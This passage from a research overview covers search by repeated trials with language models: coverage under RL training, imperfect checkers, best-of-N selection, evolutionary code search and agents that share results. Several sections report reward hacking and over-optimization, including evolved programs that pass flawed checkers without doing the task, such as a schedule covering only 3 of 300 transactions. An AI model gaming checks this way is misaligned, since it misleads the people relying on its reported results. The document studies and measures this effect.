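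Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for their AIME curves. They removed the problems that looked easy to guess, which left 18, and the base model still caught up. They also read the correct attempts at the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had solved seven of these, and leaving out one unclear case, it had at least one valid solution for five of the other six.

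A solution with a sound method can still reach the right answer partly by luck. The paper prints one of the base model's answers as an example of good reasoning. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and the final answer is right. A checker that tests only the final answer can't detect these mistakes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that flawed reasoning behind correct answers is more common on problems that a model rarely solves.

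Later work also found that this training can make a model lose solutions. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that training eliminated verified successes on more questions than it added them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, which is wrong for some of these problems.

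Researchers disagree about whether the training also adds solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these problems but stopped solving some others that it had solved before. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised coverage at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites another project, ProRL, for the argument that much longer training reaches problems the base model couldn't solve.

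Failing 256 times is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If its success rate is 0.2%, all 256 attempts fail about 60% of the time, and a second batch of 256 includes at least one success about 40% of the time, without any training. Some of the newly solved problems may be ones the base model would have solved in a second batch. The result for training on hard problems is stronger evidence because it compares total coverage instead of tracking only the problems the base model failed.

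There is also a theoretical argument that this training can't add solutions. If every attempt at a problem fails, nothing distinguishes a better attempt from a worse one, so training has nothing to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version, in which no method of this type makes progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

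This doesn't rule out learning from other problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements in each step multiply over a long chain of reasoning. Practice on easier problems can therefore raise a model's success rate on a long one from practically zero to a useful level, even if the model could already do every step.

Both sides can therefore be right about the same model. Yue and colleagues mostly tested fairly small models with modest amounts of training, so their results leave open whether much more training would change the outcome. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised coverage at every number of attempts they tested.

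### Problems with known answers and success rates near zero

Repeated attempts find solutions that a model rarely produces. Without them, Gemma-2B would have solved almost none of the contest problems. But a solution that turns up in 10,000 attempts usually has a probability of at least about one in 10,000 per attempt, which is much higher than the chance that random text forms a working program. The model's training has already made such solutions likely enough for repeated attempts to find them.

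Most of these experiments also use problems that people had already solved. Each problem therefore has a solution, usually short enough for a person to write down, and the model may have seen it or something similar in training. Moalla and colleagues used models older than the problems where they could, but they can't measure how much earlier exposure helped in the other cases. High coverage on such problems is weak evidence of how models would do on problems that no one has managed to solve.

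Solved open problems avoid this difficulty, but developers often announce successes without disclosing the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". For this reason, they fixed their list of 68 problems in advance. Epoch AI published Astra's failed attempts along with its five solutions.

Those failures can be misleading too, because a model may find the right argument but fail to express it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, 12 more than Astra solved in its tests. A different method may also succeed where one has failed. All 16 of Moalla and colleagues' attempts at another Erdős problem ended with Lean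 running out of time, although a more elaborate system using the same model had solved it.

Some problems may have a success rate of zero for practical purposes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats these as a separate group that no number of attempts can solve. Experiments can't identify this group with certainty. When GPT-5 failed a thousand further attempts at ten FrontierMath problems, its success rate on each could still have been one in 1,024, the chance of getting ten steps right when each step has even odds. At that rate, all thousand attempts would fail about 38% of the time.

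Forecasts depend heavily on how small the success rate is. A test with 10,000 attempts would most likely record no successes whether the rate was one in a million or one in 10^30, but a laboratory with more computing power could solve only the first problem.

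## Experiments with a checker that makes mistakes

Most checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Software tests miss bugs, and a language model that grades other models' work can accept a plausible mistake. These errors limit what search by trial can achieve, no matter how many trials are run.

Suppose each candidate is right with probability p. The checker accepts every right candidate, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. In a single trial it accepts a right answer with probability p and a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f, so the first accepted answer is right with probability

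p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of trials doesn't appear in this formula. If p is 1% and f is 2%, 10,000 candidates include about 100 right ones, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which about 198 pass. About 34% of the 298 accepted answers are therefore right.

More trials only raise the chance that the checker accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the chance of success after N trials is the ceiling multiplied by the chance of at least one acceptance. In this example, a search succeeds 9% of the time with ten trials, 32% with a hundred, and 34% with a million. Halving f to 1% would raise the ceiling to 50%.

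| Chance that a candidate is right (p) | Ceiling, f = 2% | Ceiling, f = 0.1% | Ceiling, f = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 50% |

Harder problems therefore need better checkers as well as more trials. If one candidate in a million is right, the checker must pass only one wrong candidate in a million for an accepted candidate to have even odds of being right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for models that train on their own accepted answers, and finds that a larger share of those answers is wrong when the model is weaker.

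Rejecting right answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half the right ones, the search takes twice as many trials. Rejections matter more when there are few attempts. In data that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses, a software agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt each, but only 25.1% after a language model rejected some of the patches.

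Different checkers tend to accept the same wrong answers, so checking every candidate twice helps less than it would if the errors were independent. Two independent checks with f = 2% would together pass one wrong answer in 2,500, which would raise the ceiling from 34% to 96%. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the models. If the models had erred independently at the same average rate, the share would have been about 15%. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on these problems, though it helped on a set of hard science questions.

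### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, described this ceiling and measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python exercises. The few tests that come with each exercise served as the checker. Much more thorough tests, which other researchers had written for the same exercises, were used to determine whether a program was actually correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

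The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This led Stroebl and colleagues to their main conclusion, that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one in any number of attempts if its accepted programs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several of the models they tested couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show how the ceiling works across a mixture of problems. They called a problem easy if the model solved it at least half the time.

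| | Easy exercises | Hard exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all exercises | 58% | 42% |
| Chance that an attempt is right | 87% | 13% |
| Chance that a wrong attempt passes | 25% | 25% |
| Ceiling, from the formula | 96% | 37% |

On average, one attempt per exercise is right 56% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise this to about 72% with this checker and to 100% with an exact one.

A wrong program that passes the tests may also be worse than no program. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point and an accepted wrong one loses 1 point. The first attempt gains 0.45 points on average. If it fails the tests, the exercise is probably hard, and a second attempt gains only 0.07 on average. A third has a negative expected gain, so it is best to stop after two, even ignoring the compute each attempt uses. If an accepted wrong program loses 10 points, it is best not to try at all.

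In the experiment, four models made 200 attempts at each exercise. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model. With smaller penalties the results varied, and the best number was much higher for the Code Llama models.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports what looks like the opposite result for strong models. On HumanEval, wrong programs from GPT-4o passed the original tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Both findings can hold because they measure different things. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. At those pass rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's are, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs to begin with.

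The conclusion about weak models depends on the quality of the tests. The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests, which made up almost half of HumanEval. Brown and colleagues showed with Lean proofs that weak models can overtake strong ones when the checker is exact.

### Majority votes and reward models

When there are no tests to run, people often choose the most common answer or use a reward model, a model trained to score answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early reward model. This trained checker scored many solutions to a problem, and the system returned the one with the highest score.

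Brown and colleagues tested three ways of selecting an answer, including a vote weighted by scores, on competition mathematics. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the best selection method, the share of problems for which the system submitted the correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, the system still submitted a wrong answer to most of the problems the model had solved.

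Majority voting plateaus because it picks the most common answer, and a right answer that appears ten times in 10,000 attempts will almost never win the vote.

Reward models are less certain to plateau, because they read the reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 solutions to grade-school problems that had correct final answers. They found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved, so a better checker would have had valid reasoning to detect.

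### Better checkers

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of checker matters. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker chose among them. The checker was either the small model itself or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly.

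| Method | Grade-school problems | Competition problems | Engineering entrance exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks its own answers | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Larger model, same instructions | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Larger model, reasoning freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect choice among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Small models did worse when they checked their own answers than when they took a vote among them. In one problem, a gardener earns $4 for each mowing after the first four. One model quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

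Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a checker approves right answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. On the grade-school problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 10% of the time. A checker's approval of the one-vote answer should therefore overturn the majority only if the checker's ratio is above about 32. The small models' ratio was 1.6 when they checked themselves, and the larger model's was 47.5.

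The likelihood ratio also determines the ceiling in the formula above. With a ratio of 47.5, an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if at least about one candidate in fifty is right. This ratio is more than high enough for choosing among four answers to a school problem, but far too low for finding a solution when only one candidate in a million is right.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the larger model would solve the problems by itself. It might have done as well or better, in which case the small models' attempts would have added nothing.

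A checker can also do better by looking for specific errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found that asking a model for more verdicts on a whole proof soon stopped helping. They instead had the model search the proof piece by piece for possible errors, then judge separately whether each one was real and serious. This raised the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b caught in research-level mathematics from 36% to 58%, with settings that wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid proofs. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the settings on the test proofs.

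Suppose 1% of candidate proofs are valid and an expert reads every proof that passes. The expert reads about 68 proofs for each valid one with the older method, and about 45 with the new method. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models for this test. With stronger models, their method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections.

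Formal proof removes the ceiling, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. But proofs are harder to write in Lean than in English, so each candidate has a lower chance, p, of succeeding. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the search takes about a thousand trials on average instead of a hundred, but the result is right. If p stays at 1% and an informal checker passes 2% of wrong proofs, the search ends sooner, but the accepted proof is wrong about two times in three. Nie and colleagues note that formalising research proofs still takes a lot of work, which is one reason to keep improving informal checkers.

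### Choosing by a noisy score

When quality is a matter of degree, the checker's mistakes reduce the gain from each trial. Suppose quality and the checker's score both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is r, then

quality = r × score + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to the score and averages zero. Choosing the candidate with the highest score raises the score by the usual best-of-N gain, but it does nothing for the noise. The expected gain in quality is therefore r times the best-of-N gain.

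| Trials | Exact score (r = 1) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

A thousand trials with a good checker (r = 0.9) beat a million with a mediocre one (r = 0.5). In the battery example, where designs last 1,000 cycles on average with a standard deviation of 100, the thousand trials would yield a battery expected to last 1,292 cycles, and the million would yield one expected to last 1,243. With the mediocre checker, it would take about 200 million trials to match the good checker's result.

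*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much data it takes to improve a checker. The checkers learn from M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. In the paper's mathematical model, the gain in quality is at most about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, however many candidates the searcher generates. This limit has the same form as the best-of-N gain on a bell curve, so a searcher has to collect more comparisons to keep benefiting from more trials.

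They tested this by training small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and using them to select from up to 8,192 answers. A large reward model stood in for human judgement. The square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached with the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but both formulas imply steep diminishing returns to data.

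### When more trials make the result worse

The rule of r times the gain depends on the score being as informative about extreme candidates as about ordinary ones, which it often isn't. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is bad but has some feature that gives it the top score. A batch of ten has a 0.1% chance of containing such a candidate, so best-of-10 is nearly always safe. A batch of 100,000 almost certainly contains at least one, and the searcher will choose it.

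Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by training reward models to imitate a "gold-standard" reward model that stood in for human judgement. As selection for high scores from the imitations became stronger, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same pattern on problems with known answers. A small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one.

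| Problems | Highest accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Their remedy is to lower the score of unusual answers, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. With this penalty, accuracy on the grade-school problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. The penalty could be a handicap in research, where the best candidate may well be unusual.

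Over-optimization doesn't happen with every checker. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When quality rises and then falls, finding the best number of trials requires some reliable measurements of quality.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, and designed a selection method that avoids this decline. But they also proved a limit for all methods. If the proposer gives the best answer with probability p and the checker's average squared error is ε², the shortfall in quality can be as large as

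¼ × √(ε²/p).

This limit is a worst case, and extra trials don't reduce it. If the best answer is a hundred times rarer, the checker's squared error has to be a hundred times smaller to keep the limit the same.

### When checking is easier than solving

Search by trial works best when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Anyone with a checker can in principle solve a problem by testing every candidate, so, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, the difference between checking and solving is the computation the search takes. The P versus NP question is whether that computation can always be avoided.

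One example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, but checking one takes only 20 steps. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), small language models trained to distinguish valid trips from invalid ones learned to do so without learning to produce valid trips.

Checking can also be harder than solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of drawing two networks with different structures. Anyone can do this by giving one network three links and the other four. But a checker has to judge any pair it receives, including two large networks with equal numbers of links that may be the same network drawn differently. In general, solving gets easier when there are more right answers, but the checker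 still has to decide borderline cases.

For some questions, producing an answer and checking it require the same knowledge. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't tell whether a proposed date is right, unless it can look it up. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. If such a model made more attempts, it would mostly produce more answers that it can't choose between.

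*Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that judging is easier than creating in creative work too, because a creator has to search for something both good and new. But the judgement is approximate, so selection improves the average result without guaranteeing a good one.

Checking a solution may also be easier than finding one but still take a lot of time or money. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of AI discovery, shows that the resources available for checking can then limit the rate of discovery. If a group's experts can read only ten proofs a day, writing more proofs would help only if an automatic checker could pick a better ten for them to read.

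## Experiments in which trials build on earlier trials

In most of the experiments so far, every attempt started from scratch. Evolutionary search instead makes new candidates by changing earlier ones that scored well. This helps only if the score gives partial credit, as the clicking dials did for the thief.

The number of trials saved grows quickly with the length of the solution. When a solution takes 20 steps and each guess at a step is right half the time, attempts from scratch succeed about once in a million. If a checker can confirm each step, the search takes two guesses per step on average, or 40 in all.

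### How evolutionary search works

A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. An evolutionary search for a good arrangement works like this:

1. The system keeps a store of programs with their scores. At first the store may hold only one, such as a program that puts equal circles in rows.
2. The system picks a parent from the store, usually a program with a high score.
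3. It writes a prompt containing the task, the parent's code and often a few other stored programs.
4. A language model replies with a changed program.
5. The checker runs the new program, confirms that no circles overlap, and adds up the radii.
6. The new program goes into the store with its score, and the system picks another parent.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. The programs it stores usually search for an arrangement rather than contain one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

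Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements lead towards large ones, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. If a candidate's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores, as in most of the problems that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over, evolutionary search does no better than blind trial, despite its longer prompts.

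Partial credit can also mislead. A search that always modifies the best program so far may reach one that no small change improves, even though a very different program would score higher. Many systems therefore sometimes pick weaker parents, run several separate populations, or reserve places in the store for unusual programs.

It isn't clear how much these precautions help. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search set-ups on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No set-up was reliably best. Versions of OpenEvolve, an elaborate open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler ones. Early scores predicted final scores, so starting several set-ups and dropping the weak ones worked better than committing to one at random.

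*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a very simple search that stores only the best program so far, asks a model for up to 512 changed versions of it, and keeps the best result. With a small OpenAI model, the search reached a total radius of 2.635983 on the circle problem after about 7,200 programs, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It also did better than making the same number of independent changes to the original program. But on a problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods showed no clear difference.

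### Many short runs or a few long ones

A search that generates 8,000 programs can use one run of 8,000 steps or 40 runs of 200. A longer run can build a longer chain of improvements, while separate runs give more chances of a good start. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off between depth (the length of each run) and width (the number of runs). They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and steps.

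The best split between the number of runs and their length depended on the method, the task and the budget. On PRISM, a task that involves placing language models on shared processors, the EvoX method did best with four runs of 196 steps at a tenth of the full budget, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. But the choice hardly mattered, because both methods scored within 0.1% of their final result in a single full-length run.

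The number of runs also changed which method ranked first. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The table gives the expected area of that smallest triangle.

| Method | Best of 1 run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |

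AdaEvolve ranks first with one run, but EvoX ranks first with forty. As with the battery designs, a high average matters most when there are few tries, while a wide spread of results matters most when there are many. Most papers in this field report one to three runs, so their rankings may not hold for someone who can do more runs.

The largest change in the results came instead from a gap in a checker. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277 while EvoX's scored 4,386. But AdaEvolve's program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the checker didn't test for missing ones. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this gap, so a comparison based on one or three runs would probably have missed it.

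### Comparing methods by tokens

Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this is unfair because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and grows during the run. On their five tasks, evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, independent sampling should therefore get about six times as many attempts.

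They compared the two at equal token cost and removed programs that had fooled the checkers. Evolutionary search then did no more than 5% better in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and slightly worse in one of those 12. It did 23–28% better in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

Counting tokens changed the results less than the paper's title suggests. The average advantage of evolutionary search fell only from 9% to 7%, because independent sampling had almost stopped improving and gained little from extra attempts. Removing the programs that fooled the checkers had a much larger effect. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best score fell from five times that of independent sampling to 2% above it. On Cloudcast, a task about copying data cheaply between data centres, EvoX and AdaEvolve had the same 5% advantage over independent sampling once such programs were removed.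 EvoX had seemed to overtake AdaEvolve when it had 40 runs, but its top program had understated the prices.

A 4% advantage is large on the circle problem. It is roughly the difference between a total radius of 2.53 and 2.63, while recent records differ only in the fourth decimal place or beyond. The comparison also stops at about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used, when their scores were still rising.

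The value of building on earlier programs depends partly on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 53–59% on Cloudcast at equal token cost, compared with at most 5% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method $20 per problem and reached a similar result. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A simple method that shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual comparisons.

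### Better search in place of larger models

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) argues that many systems need expensive models only because their stores fill up with near-copies of one program. The LEVI system starts by asking for several deliberately different programs and keeps even weak ones. It divides its store into cells by features such as the number of loops in the code, and keeps only the best program in each cell. A small model makes about 90% of the changes. A larger model is occasionally given the best programs from several cells and proposes one of a new kind.

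LEVI beat the best published scores of five other systems on six of seven computing tasks. It spent $4.50 per task on most of them, while the others had spent $15 to $30 per task with larger models. Two of the six results, on transaction scheduling and Cloudcast, are less certain because the checkers for those tasks accept some invalid programs.

A comparison in which every system used the same small model gives better evidence about the search itself. After 750 programs, LEVI averaged 67.6 on transaction scheduling, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA, another evolutionary system. On a task about running jobs on cheap computers that may be withdrawn at any time, LEVI scored 50.2 with its varied starting programs and 42.3 without them, which was hardly better than the original program.

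Better search made the larger model unnecessary on some tasks but not on others. On transaction scheduling, LEVI did slightly better without the larger model on the same budget. On a task of spreading work evenly among processors, it scored 63.9 with the larger model and 57.2 without it, because the small model kept producing programs with the same structure. A small model may be enough to refine a good design, but the larger model was more likely to suggest a new design.

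*SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly and also uses a cheap model to turn the record of failures into advice for later attempts. Across 176 tasks, its system matched or beat systems that used an expensive model throughout, at up to 80% lower cost.

### Why searches stop improving

A family of constructions is a set of solutions that share a basic design, such as arrangements of circles in rows. Changing one member usually produces another member of the same family, so a search can reach the best member and then stop improving. In *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search*, Ono Filho (2026) tried to test whether this explains why searches plateau.

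His main example is a game in which the searcher chooses a probability distribution and draws four numbers from it. The aim is to maximise the chance that the first three add up to less than twice the fourth. The best known value is 0.4007. A small model running on a laptop reached 0.3816 after 600 programs. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.3897 after about 100 programs but did not improve in 17 further rounds. Tripling the time each program could run added only 0.0002.

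Ono Filho first concluded that the models were confined to one family of solutions and lacked the idea behind the best known one, but he later changed his mind. The programs could use only a fixed grid of numbers, while the best known value is a limit that finer grids approach. His own hand-written solutions using the known idea scored 0.3850 on a grid of 5,000 numbers and 0.3888 on a grid of 4 million. The best programs from the longer runs already had much the same structure. So the plateau probably came from the grid, and more trials on that grid would have gained little.

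Two other plateaus may still be limits of a family. One occurred on the problem of splitting 180! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 180) into 180 factors so that the smallest is as large as possible. All eight versions of the search stopped at the same value, 77% of the way from the starting score to the best known one. But each run tested only 120 programs, so a longer search might have got further.

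Ono Filho also tried giving the model the idea behind the best known solution to the game. When he described it in words, the model followed the description and scored worse than without it, averaging 0.327 instead of 0.352. When he supplied a crude program based on the idea, the search raised the program's score from 0.273 to 0.358. Three runs of each kind are weak evidence, but they suggest that the search was better at improving a working program than at turning a description into one.

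Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems and found that much of the work was repetitive. The most common change was to adjust numbers in an existing program, although changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. Each run had 100 steps, but the best program was typically four to six changes away from the starting one, and most of the other steps did not contribute to it.

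A person can sometimes get a search past a plateau by restating the problem. On one of Gideoni and colleagues' problems, where lower values are better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to only 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, a gain about 20 times as large as the first.

### Agents that share their results

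Several searches can also build on each other's results while they run. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested this with agents (models that can run programs and use tools over many steps). The agents had the same instructions and no leader, and they posted their results and failures in a shared folder. Each began with a different approach and was to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

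The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average chance, over 25 games, that at least one agent finishes the game.

| Agents | Working independently | Sharing results | Independent agents needed to match sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
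| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

It took about four times as many independent agents to match three agents that shared results, and more than six times as many to match five. Each sharing agent wrote more text, so the difference in tokens was smaller. The independent agents used 3.8 times as many tokens to match the team of three and 4.9 times as many to match the team of five.

These multiples are less certain than they look, because teams of five finished only four of the 25 games. In one of these, LP85, all 64 independent attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Excluding LP85 lowers the estimate from 33 independent agents to about 16. Even if each independent attempt at LP85 had about a one in 21 chance of success, all 64 would fail 5% of the time, and at that success rate 22 independent agents would match the team on that game. In two of the other games, the published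 rates imply that only one of the 64 independent attempts succeeded, so one more success in either would have changed the multiple noticeably.

Giving a single agent more moves didn't help as much as sharing between agents. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves finished neither LP85 nor another game, SB26, while teams of five with the same total number of moves finished them 65% and 15% of the time, respectively. Using a better model made a much larger difference than sharing. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games.

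Sharing also produced two records. In one task, agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces made of squares into as small a rectangle as possible. The best team of three sharing agents filled 94.5% of the space on average, compared with 88.3% for the best independent agent and 89.4% for the previous record. There were 20 team runs and 60 single runs, so both used the same total agent time.

In the other task, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four sharing agents produced a 1,957-byte program after 96 hours. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

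### Why sharing helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose a task has two stages. One agent would need a day for the first and nine days for the second, and another would need nine days and then one. Working separately, both finish after ten days. If they share results, the first agent completes stage one in a day, the second completes stage two the next day, and the task takes two days. In general,

time when working independently = the smallest of the agents' total times,

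time when sharing = the sum of the smallest times for each stage.

If a chain has 20 stages that each take an agent a day on average, and the times vary at random as in Park and colleagues' model, one agent needs an average of 20 days to finish. The fastest of five independent agents needs about 15, and five agents that share every result need four. Independent agents don't shorten a long chain much because, to finish far sooner, one of them would have to be lucky at nearly every stage.

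The model assumes that agents can share results without overhead and keep searching in different directions. It also sets no minimum time for a stage, so it leaves out the limit that slow tests impose.

With only one stage, the two formulas give the same time. This may explain why sharing showed no benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks where agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is any good. Two sharing agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. There were only two team runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

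Independent agents also did better with small budgets, because coordination takes work. On ARC-AGI-3 they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When Park and colleagues gave each of five agents a fifth of the usual moves, so that the team had the same total as a single agent, the team did worse than the single agent on LP85 and SB26. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that twenty parallel AlphaEvolve searches that shared their best constructions needed more model calls in total than two did to beat a known bound, though they beat it much sooner.

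Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, used shared results to improve the training of language models, where each full test takes a lot of computing. Five linked searches tested ideas on small parts of the training data and moved the most promising ones to larger tests. With the same total computing, they produced 13 designs that met the success criteria in full training, while five searches that used full training throughout produced none. But the smaller tests also allowed the linked searches 100 steps each instead of 14, so sharing doesn't explain the whole difference.

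Peng and colleagues gave linked and separate searches the same number of steps on five recommendation datasets. Sharing between searches raised the average best gain from 7.0% to 9.0%, but the linked searches did better on only three of the five datasets.

### More trials or discovered structure

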